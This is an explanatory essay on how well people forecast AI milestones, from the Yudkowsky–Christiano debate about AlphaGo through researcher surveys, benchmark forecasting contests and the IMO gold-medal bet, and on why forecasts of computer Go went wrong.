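Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both write about the risks of AI, disagree about what AlphaGo implies for AI in general. Yudkowsky thinks AI could become far more capable in a sudden leap, while Christiano expects fast but fairly continuous progress. Go became a test case because it was one of the few areas where people had measured AI performance for decades.

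Yudkowsky, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, argues that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Most of its ingredients, such as the standard mathematics of neural networks, already existed. A system can therefore share 19 of 20 crucial ideas with its successor without having 95% of the successor's ability. Playing strength jumped even though the ideas behind it had accumulated steadily.

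In a written discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano replied that the jump was smaller than it seemed. He estimated that programs had reached 4 or 5 dan amateur in 2012, and that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger. That roughly matched a trend of one stone a year, and he attributed one of the stones to AlphaGo's extra hardware. The best human players were only another stone or two ahead of that version, so he did not consider passing them a big discontinuity.

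Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure of progress. He said that Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone looking back could have searched for another one that made AlphaGo seem predictable. He thought going from a 5 dan amateur to a 9 dan professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, the difference between one amateur rank and the next. The graph behind his trend was also made before AlphaGo, so nobody could have drawn it to make AlphaGo look ordinary.

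Christiano conceded that his first calculation understated the change, because DeepMind's program kept improving rapidly. He put the strongest later version about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He thought that hardware explained at least two of those years and that self-play had inflated the ratings, but his best guess was still about ten years. The two men therefore disagreed less about the size of the whole change than it seemed from Christiano's opening argument.

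People still disagreed about whether a similar jump could happen in a field where far more was at stake. Christiano's best argument is that hardly anyone had invested in computer Go, so one well-funded team could make years of progress at once. Where many companies compete and a small improvement is worth a lot of money, somebody will usually have made the easy gains already. He said that big jumps become much rarer as a technology grows in importance, and he saw deep learning becoming that kind of industry.

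Yudkowsky's best reply is that money and attention don't guarantee smooth change. He noted that financial markets had just reacted sharply to the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, weeks after he had read about them. If well-informed investors could react that late, he saw no reason to assume that companies would foresee the value of an AI advance and spread its effects over many years.

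Chess gives Christiano some support. More people had worked on it for longer, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years, nearly as large as AlphaGo's unadjusted lead over Crazy Stone. Hardware complicates the 2008 jump too. Grace noted that the Swedish rating list behind these figures moved to faster computers just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

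DeepMind's internal records would be better evidence. They might show how many designs the team tried before settling on AlphaGo's and how strong the second-best one was, both questions raised on Issawiki. A long series of versions, each a little stronger than the last, would suggest that the public saw a jump only because DeepMind had kept its progress secret. If one change took the program from amateur to professional strength, that would support Yudkowsky's view.

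When Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with parts removed, its rating fell by 474 points without the value network, equal to about two years of earlier progress, and by 813 points without the policy network, equal to about three and a half years. This suggests that single ideas can produce large steps. But the researchers had designed AlphaGo to use both networks, and a program built from the start without one of them might have lost less.

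Another useful experiment would be to give the older programs the same hardware and a team of 20 people. If they came close to AlphaGo's strength, the old trend mostly reflected a lack of investment, as Christiano believes. If they stayed near 6 or 7 dan, the new method must have caused most of the jump.

Neither experiment would show how AI progresses once large companies compete over it. Better evidence on that question would be a jump as large as AlphaGo's on a measure that several well-funded teams were already trying hard to improve, because Yudkowsky's view allows for such jumps while Christiano's makes them very unlikely. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky had offered no short-term predictions that could settle their disagreement before advanced AI arrived.

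## Were later AI milestones forecast any better?

Forecasts of later milestones are better documented than forecasts of the Go result. Surveys and tournaments recorded many people's answers to the same questions, so we can count the forecasts that were too early as well as those that were too late. Forecasters did no better on milestones in language and mathematics than the Go experts had, and some did worse. They expected too much of AI in a few other areas, such as folding laundry. In 2025, a large group came close in forecasting several test scores about a year ahead.

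### Surveys of researchers in 2016 and 2019

The first large survey went out two months after the Lee Sedol match. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey covered 32 milestones and asked a random group of at least 24 people about each. Respondents estimated when a milestone would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

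Each person gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI reaching the milestone. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. For playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, the forecast was 3.6 years, or early 2020. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players in July 2019, about half a year earlier than forecast.

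*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) combined the same 2016 answers differently, by taking the median of the curves' parameters, and got mid-2021 for poker. The error was therefore half a year or two years, depending on the method. The method mattered far more for Atari video games, where the milestone was to outperform professional game testers on every game without built-in knowledge of particular games. The first method gave 2025 and the second gave late 2033. DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human benchmark in March 2020.

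Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey in autumn 2019, with a final sample of 296 researchers. The group gave the Atari milestone an even chance of being reached by 2024. Five to six months after they answered, DeepMind announced that it had reached it. Relative to the actual wait, their error was larger than Rémi Coulom's for Go, which he guessed would take ten years and took just under two.

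Across the whole list, researchers expected more milestones than were reached, although poker and Atari both came earlier than predicted. The probabilities given in 2016 implied that 3.92 milestones would arrive by January 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted only two. The 2019 respondents had expected 1.65, and one arrived. Both gaps could easily be due to chance, since the 95% range was 1 to 7 for the first survey and 0 to 4 for the second.

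These findings are consistent. If forecasters give each of 20 milestones a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date, they should expect four to arrive by then. If only two do, the forecasters were too optimistic overall, even though both milestones arrived before the year by which forecasters gave them a 50% chance. Forecasters will seem too cautious to anyone who looks only at what AI has already achieved, because the milestones that are running late haven't happened yet.

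The count may be a little unfair to the 2016 group, who predicted when a milestone would be feasible rather than when somebody would reach it. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked instead about public achievements, which are easier to check.

This distinction matters for Angry Birds, a video game in which players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to beat the best human players in three years, sooner than any other milestone on the list. The 2019 group expected this in late 2022, and researchers in a third survey, in 2022, expected it in 2024. Both later groups again expected it before any other milestone. No program had done it by June 2023. Judged by what happened, the 2016 forecast was too early. We don't know whether a rich laboratory could have done it by 2019, since nobody seems to have put an effort like AlphaGo's into it.

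### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated her survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and 740 respondents, most of them new. The writer Scott Alexander compared the two rounds, and three judges helped him decide which milestones AI had reached (*Through a Glass Darkly*, 2023). The table shows some of the results. The first column of dates comes from the averaged curves that Grace and colleagues published. The second comes from Alexander, who seems to have used only the question that asked for a year.

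| Milestone | 2016, published average | 2016, as Alexander gives it | 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | Early 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
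| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | Early 2022 | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Outperform testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2020, according to Zhang and colleagues; not by June 2023, according to Alexander |

Alexander found the 2016 answers astonishingly good. He counted six milestones that came sooner than expected and six that came later or were overdue, though his own dates put at least seven in the second group. His best example was the history essay, which the experts had correctly predicted for 2023. But that date comes from only one of two questions that should have had the same answer, and the published average was 2026, three years too late.

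The 2022 round looked much worse. By June 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones in Alexander's comparison, all earlier than the respondents had predicted. The earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so any milestone reached by then had to be early. The stronger evidence of a problem is that the respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should eventually come that early, and fewer than three within a year.

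Three of the nine milestones had already been reached when the survey went out. Pluribus had won at poker three years earlier, yet the respondents predicted that milestone for 2027. Perhaps they assumed that a question about the future wouldn't include something already done. That wouldn't explain their estimates for five other milestones, which ChatGPT met when it appeared about three months after the survey closed. The respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years, so they overestimated the wait by a factor of at least 16, compared with about five and a half for Coulom.

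The experts weren't much better at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

Alexander also measured how far each date had moved between the two surveys. A date would have stayed the same if people had kept their views about when something would happen, and moved six years later if they had kept saying "about six years from now". The median shift was three years, halfway between the two. A few dates moved much earlier, by 29 years for proving publishable theorems, 24 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and 14 for writing a bestseller.

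### How the wording changes the date

Small changes in a question moved the answers by more than most of the errors above. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The first group gave an even chance of this happening within 45 years, and the second group within 122 years.

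The form of the question also affected the forecasts. A survey can fix the probability and ask for the year ("when will there be a 50% chance?") or fix the year and ask for the probability ("how likely is it within ten years?"). A consistent person would give the same forecast either way, but people asked for a year gave earlier dates. For one milestone on recognising new kinds of object, Alexander found that the first form gave a 50% chance by 2020 and the second gave 50% by 2026. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019 for human-level AI, where asking for a year roughly halved the expected wait. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so both research teams combined the two.

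Forecasts also varied by where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected it in 74 years. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

A date forecast by a survey that turns out to be right within two or three years is weak evidence of foresight, because wording the question differently could have moved the date by that much.

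### Forecasts of test scores

Judges can disagree about whether an essay is good, as they did about Atari, but a score on a fixed test leaves less room for argument. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to their accuracy, predicted the best score any system would have reached on each benchmark by 30 June in each of the next four years.

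On MATH, a benchmark of problems from mathematics contests, the best score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high school to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1% and the best system scored about 68%. Both results were far out in the tail of the forecasters' probability distributions, so they had been confident in predictions that turned out to be wrong. Their forecast for a video-recognition test was also slightly low, but progress was slower than they had predicted on a test of whether image-recognition programs can cope with deliberately altered pictures.

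The MATH result came out on the day the forecast fell due and raised the record by 43 points, from about 7%. The forecast of 12.7% was 38 points too low, but it would have been nearly six points too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. The result still counts against the forecasters, who had left almost no room for such a large jump, but a single date is a poor way to measure a score that can change this much in a day.

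Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which prevented forecasters from entering very wide ranges on some questions. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a separate prediction without that limit. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, though none had registered predictions that could confirm it.

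The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports a best MATH score of 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and an MMLU score slightly above his median for that benchmark. Metaculus forecasters did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were far too low on MMLU for the second year running. Their MMLU median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt thought just combining two published methods would give 74.2%.

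Steinhardt graded his own forecasts on only two questions, so luck could explain much of his success. He checked his reasoning as well as his numbers, and found that he had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH in advance but had forgotten that larger models usually also learn from more data.

At least one participant in Hypermind's contest skipped the MMLU question after learning the score of GPT-4, OpenAI's next language model, many months before it became public.

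A larger exercise covered the whole of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter and social media. The table gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks. RE-Bench measures machine-learning research on a scale where 1 is human expert level.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
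|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, but others missed. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected a gain of about 16 points, and the actual gain was nine. On Cybench, they expected 27 points, and the gain was 47. Some had thought that companies would be reluctant to report high cybersecurity scores, since the scores would be evidence that their models could be used in attacks.

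These forecasts were clearly better than those from 2021, over a similar length of time, but they came from different people. About half of these forecasters expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, so they were inclined to predict fast progress in a year when progress was fast. However, those who expected that milestone after 2030 did as well on the survey as the rest, or slightly better. Updated starting scores also helped. The organisers raised several of them a few weeks after the survey opened, when OpenAI's o3 model set new records. On FrontierMath, the starting score rose from 2% to 24%, more than half of the way to the final result.

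### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school students. In November 2021, two months after their argument about AlphaGo, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about whether an AI system built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. This gave them the kind of short-term test that Christiano had wanted. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025.

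Christiano had worked out in advance how much evidence this result would provide. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result was one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour (log₂(16/8) = 1). If no system had won, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit (log₂(92/84)). An observer who had trusted the two equally could now trust Yudkowsky's judgment up to twice as much as Christiano's, though Christiano thought a smaller change would be reasonable because neither of them had studied the question closely.

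Christiano didn't think the result would be much evidence about whether progress is smooth where many people are working hard, because few had invested in automated theorem proving and there was no trend to extrapolate. He had said much the same about Go. But he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff in AI from 30% to 50%.

A group of AI experts was about as doubtful as Christiano, and a group of superforecasters was more doubtful. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject specialists. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to a gold medal by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. By Christiano's measure, the experts scored almost two bits higher than the superforecasters.

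A few people came much closer. One reader of Christiano's post gave 30%. Another said he had bet the price down from 58% to 40% on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, because he thought it was too high. Few people had traded by then, so the price may reflect the views of a few enthusiasts more than informed opinion, but it was still the best forecast on record from that time.

Gold at the International Math Olympiad looked closer after July 2024, when AI systems reached silver-medal standard. That October, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* had a median of July 2026. In March 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025, though only 15 people had answered. Neither question can be scored against the July 2025 result, because both set extra conditions on the system.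 In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) posted a simpler question about the equivalent programming contest. The crowd's date was 28 November 2025, but Metaculus judged that AI had reached that milestone nearly ten months earlier, on 3 February.

The year an AI system first wins a gold medal depends partly on luck. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* calls medals "a fickle metric", because the score needed for gold depends on how the human contestants do that year. A set of problems that are hard for people but easy for machines would make gold much easier for a machine to win. Partly for this reason, Christiano had raised his estimate from 4% for solving the hardest problem to 8% for winning gold. With four contests, an AI system had four chances to get such a set.

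### Which way do the errors lean?

Since about 2021, most forecasts about language and mathematics have predicted slower progress than occurred. In other areas, some forecasts have been too slow and others too fast, and the overall record depends heavily on which forecasts one counts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gives the clearest evidence of underestimation. It asked about the Olympiad, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. On average across these four questions, the superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved a probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts had given them 24.6%. These four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four unrelated ones would be, because all four questions depend on progress in language models, and somebody who misjudged that progress would get them all wrong. For the same reason, the five milestones that ChatGPT reached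 at once were closer to one surprise than to five.

On the tournament's questions about climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only in AI. The AI experts' greater accuracy may therefore owe as much to optimism about their own field as to better knowledge of it.

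Across all 38 questions that the institute could score by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule that continued the existing trend, or even one that assumed no change. Many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which favours both rules.

Whether forecasts look too fast or too slow also depends on the period. Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that funds work on AI, cites an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that had been settled by July 2021. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. A year later, Steinhardt's contest and the arrival of ChatGPT suggested the reverse.

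Metaculus forecasters have also changed their minds in both directions about when AI will be able to do a broad range of human tasks. According to Alexander, the forecast date on one such question fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason he could identify, before dropping sharply in April 2022. If the 2023 forecast is right, the forecast from three years earlier was 25 years too late. Whatever the true date turns out to be, at least some of these revisions went the wrong way.

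Forecasters in the 2025 survey underestimated some effects of AI outside the laboratory and overestimated others. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

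A history built from famous results would exaggerate how consistently forecasters predicted milestones too late. AlphaGo, ChatGPT and the Olympiad medals attracted attention partly because they came earlier than expected, while a robot's continued failure to fold laundry doesn't make headlines. The researcher surveys avoid this problem because their milestones were chosen in advance, but they depend on somebody deciding fairly when a milestone has been met, which is still difficult. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of forecasts about film-making by AI, reports that an AI model first judged one milestone to have been met. When asked for specific examples, the models could find only scenes simpler than the milestone required.

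## Why did informed people get the dates wrong?

Most of the dated forecasts about Go were too late, but Feng-hsiung Hsu, Hiroshi Yamashita and Michael Bowling came close. A good explanation of the errors should apply more to the people who were wrong than to these three. This test is rough because there are so few forecasts and only some have recorded reasons, but it separates the stronger explanations from the weaker ones.

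### A trend set by small teams

The old trend, in which Go programs improved by about one rank a year, came from small teams with modest machines, so extending it estimated when a small team would beat the world champion. DeepMind then made a far larger effort.

Brundage thought that forecasters could have expected new effort, data and hardware to lift progress above the old trend, even though they couldn't have known how strong the resulting program would be. Chess offered a precedent. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, a dedicated IBM team spent more than a decade building Deep Blue, and people widely expected it to challenge Kasparov, but AlphaGo seemed to appear without warning.

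David Levy said he was wrong because he hadn't accounted for Demis Hassabis taking on Go. The experts Alex Champandard met did allow for a concerted effort by a company like Google, and were right that this would speed up progress. Hsu also assumed a serious engineering project, since he asked what a purpose-built machine could do.

Yamashita's forecast is harder to explain, because he extended the small-team trend and was only a year early. He made the forecast in 2011, while programs were still improving quickly. They then stalled at 6 dan, and without DeepMind they would probably have missed his date by several years. He foresaw neither the slowdown nor DeepMind's effort, and their effects on the date roughly cancelled out.

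Money and hardware alone weren't enough, since AlphaGo without its neural networks was weaker than Crazy Stone. Brundage doubted that anyone could have used AlphaGo's algorithms to build a superhuman program on the computers of ten or twenty years earlier. A forecaster therefore had to judge both when such a project would become worth starting and how much it would achieve.

### The limits of the method in use

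In July 2014, fifteen months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the best way to judge a Go position was to use random play-outs rather than evaluate it directly. They expected further gains from adding a little knowledge to the random moves, such as a library of small patterns of stones. Some researchers had tried to make programs learn an unfamiliar game from its rules, but no machine-learning approach had truly succeeded.

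That was a fair account of the field in 2014, but a poor guide to what happened in 2015, when AlphaGo revived position evaluation with a value network trained on games of self-play. The techniques it combined were already public. Silver and Hassabis point out that DeepMind's algorithms had learned dozens of Atari games from raw pixels in 2014, and Clark and Storkey published their Go network that December. A forecaster still had to guess how well neural networks and tree search would work together.

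Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, explain why such guesses are difficult by distinguishing "grind", progress through hard work and money, from "insight", progress through unexpected ideas. People estimate grind fairly well. Video-game companies, for example, often announce release dates that are too early, but seldom absurdly so. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, because they know that insights are hard to foresee. AlphaGo needed a lot of grind, but people still dispute how much insight it needed.

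People can also give up on a method too early. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of language understanding. GPT-3's developers suspected that its basic design was the problem and suggested training a model of similar size with a different design. But Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design and used about eight times as much training compute, did clearly better than chance.

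Rémi Coulom may have guessed ten years because he judged Go by the limits of the existing method. He knew better than almost anyone how hard it was to improve a program built on Monte Carlo tree search. However, Hsu also expected an existing method to reach the milestone, and his date was right.

### Difficulty for people and the size of the game

Writers on computer Go often began with the enormous number of possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues listed this number for several games, along with how well computers played them in 2014. Programs played perfectly at checkers, which has 10^20 positions, and were superhuman at chess, which has 10^45. On the full Go board, which has 10^172, they played at the level of strong amateurs.

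Go on a 9 by 9 board was an exception to this pattern even then. It has 10^38 positions, ten million times fewer than chess, but programs had matched the best professionals at it, not surpassed them.

The number of positions was an even worse guide to dates. According to Silver and Hassabis, computers mastered noughts and crosses in 1952, checkers in 1994 and chess in 1997, which is also the order of their number of positions. The step from noughts and crosses to checkers multiplied the number of positions by 10^16 and took 42 years. The step from checkers to chess multiplied it by 10^25 and took three years. The step from chess to Go multiplied it by 10^127 and took 19 years.

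Size matters most to a program that has to search nearly everything, and AlphaGo did not.

Other people judged Go by how hard it is for humans, but a skill that takes a person decades to learn need not take a machine as long. Chou Chun-hsun, the professional who lost to Fuego on the small board in 2009, had studied the game for almost 20 years. AlphaGo Zero needed three days to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. By contrast, folding laundry is easy for people but was still too hard for robots in 2023. Go does have one difficulty that affects both people and computers, according to a New Yorker article quoted by the American Go Association. It is often unclear whether a group of stones is surrounding the enemy or being surrounded, and therefore who is ahead, which was a real obstacle for programs like Deep Blue.

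This way of judging difficulty probably influenced Piet Hut, who compared the programs of 1997 with human beginners. It doesn't explain Nick Bostrom's forecast, which he based on how fast programs were improving.

### Unpublished work

Anyone making a forecast between October 2015, when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, and the announcement in January 2016 lacked the most important fact.

Secrecy explains much less about the earlier forecasts. Levy, Hut and the forum player of 2011 gave their dates years before DeepMind had a result to hide. When Coulom made his guess in May 2014, a program like AlphaGo almost certainly didn't exist yet, so to guess better he would have needed to know what DeepMind was planning. Hassabis knew those plans and predicted the right year, if the forum account of his expectations is accurate.

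The published results were also easy to misread. Brundage recounts that Hassabis said Facebook's darkforest had lost to Zen in a tournament. Its developers had explained in a footnote to the latest version of their paper that it would have won if not for a glitch.

### The range of human skill

Adding hardware was enough to take AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Brundage took this as a sign that human skill may span a fairly narrow part of the possible range. If so, a program that improves steadily will seem weak for years and then quickly pass from amateur to superhuman. He saw something similar in Atari games, where programs were close to human performance only around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016 their average score was about six times the human level. The median, which a few huge scores would not inflate, was also well above human level.

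Grace found much slower progress when she measured Go programs across the whole human range. The first Go program dates from 1968. Programs were already better than human beginners by 1987 but became superhuman only in 2017, so they took more than 30 years to get from beginner to champion level.

The two findings are compatible because they cover different parts of the range of playing strength. The amateur scale spans more than 30 stones, while the professional scale spans only two or three. A program can therefore spend decades below professional level and only a few years passing through it.

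A forecaster who overlooked this could easily have been off by several years. In 2014 the best programs were 6 dan amateurs, nine ranks below a 9 dan professional but only 340 points below on the European rating scale. At one rank a year, they would have needed nine years to catch up, which is close to Bostrom's "about a decade", but at 100 points a year they would have caught up in late 2017. DeepMind's ratings put Lee nearly seven years of progress ahead of the best programs, which gives 2021. We don't know whether Bostrom counted each professional rank as a full year of progress, but if he did, the mistake added between two and six years to his forecast.

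### Pass-or-fail measures

A test that gives no credit for partial success can hide steady progress. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, its chance of completing the task is p^50. Improving reliability per step from 90% to 99% raises that chance from 0.5% to about 61%.

The next table shows what happens if the system halves its error rate every year.

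| Year | Errors per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.625% | 73% |

Progress per step is perfectly regular, but someone who sees only the last column has almost nothing to extrapolate from at first. On a test of 100 such tasks, the system would have about a 60% chance of scoring zero in the first year.

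Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether this effect explains why some language models improve suddenly as they get larger. Wei and colleagues call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of their examples, a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. LaMDA, a Google model, did not improve sharply until 10^23 FLOP.

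Wei and colleagues recognised that strict scoring could make gradual progress look abrupt. On six tasks, they found that models gave increasing probability to the correct answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered this "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose a category.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring explained far more than that. Their model of the effect uses the same formula as the 50-step example, with each digit of an answer as a step. When they counted the wrong digits in GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems, instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, the jump became a smooth improvement. A larger set of problems showed that even the smallest models did better than chance under the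 strict scoring.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent there appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. The second measure could explain jumps on multiple-choice tasks. When they scored LaMDA on the probabilities it gave to each option instead, its jumps on those tasks disappeared.

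Later studies found that some jumps remain under gradual measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on MMLU and a similar exam benchmark, C-Eval, during training. Scores improved only after the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell below a threshold. This held for two gradual measures as well as for accuracy. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to do addition, changing only the random starting conditions. The results fell into two separate groups, even on a gradual measure, so chance can decide whether a particular model learns the skill.

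Strict scoring still explains part of the pattern. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) shows that a smooth improvement in predicting single words or digits produces an S-shaped jump in scores on tasks that require getting many in a row right. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported cases.

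A gradual measure doesn't necessarily give a date either. Wei and colleagues could see the probabilities improving but couldn't tell from them when the scores would rise. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task performance as a challenge, even with carefully constructed measures. On one benchmark, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts only when the smaller models used at least about 1/100 of the target model's training compute.

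Pass-or-fail scoring probably caused little of the error in Go. Beating the champion is pass-or-fail, but forecasters could also track progress through ranks and handicap games. A five-game match does make the final stage look more sudden, because a player rated 200 points below the opponent has a 24% chance of winning each game but only about a 9% chance of winning the match. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has a 91% chance of winning the match. At the old rate of progress, a program would gain those 400 points in less than two years.

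### Too little feedback

Armstrong and Sotala summarise earlier research on when expert judgment is reliable. Experts do well when a task is repeated, its outcomes are fairly predictable and they soon find out whether they were right, especially if they can break the problem into parts and analyse it objectively. They do badly on one-off problems in changing conditions, where feedback comes late or never. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets almost none of the conditions for good judgment.

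The two researchers then examined 95 predictions of that date, made since 1950. Experts often disagreed by fifty years, so many of them must be badly wrong. Of the 62 experts, 21 predicted human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Most of the others couldn't yet be scored, so the study is better evidence that expertise made no visible difference than of how large the errors were. Armstrong also had to reduce vague statements and ranges to a single year.

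Go was a better subject for forecasting than human-level AI. Forecasters had ratings to analyse, could separate the rate of improvement from the gap left to close, and saw every year whether programs had improved. But they could find out only once, after many years, whether they had the championship date right. *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, a blog post, reports that Darren Cook asked computer Go enthusiasts in 1997 when programs would reach 1 dan amateur and when they would beat world champions. Anyone who answered the second question had to wait 19 years to learn whether they were right. Levy did have feedback from chess, where his prediction had been right, but he still made a large error in Go.

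Poor feedback can explain why forecasters such as Coulom and Yamashita disagreed so much, but not why most of the wrong forecasts were too late, since inexperienced forecasters could just as easily have guessed too early.

Armstrong and Sotala recommend simple models, which often do better than the experts who supply the criteria for them, and Brundage agrees. But Bostrom's extrapolation was no better than Coulom's guess. An extrapolation can only be as accurate as its estimates of the rate of progress and the remaining gap.

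### Which causes mattered most

The table ranks the causes by how well the Go record supports them.

| Cause | Support from the Go record | Could a better estimate have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A large company multiplied the inputs | Strong. Levy named it as his mistake, and experts who allowed for it were right. | Partly. It could show what more hardware would achieve, but not whether a company would pay for it. |
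| 2. A new combination of methods | Strong. AlphaGo was far weaker without either network. | Mostly not. |
| 3. A narrow range of skill at the top | Moderate. It may account for two to six years of Bostrom's forecast. | Yes, by using ratings instead of ranks. |
| 4. Little feedback | Moderate. It fits the disagreement among experts, but not the direction of their errors. | No. Forecasters needed practice on questions with known answers. |
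| 5. Unpublished work | Weak, except from October 2015 to January 2016. | No. |
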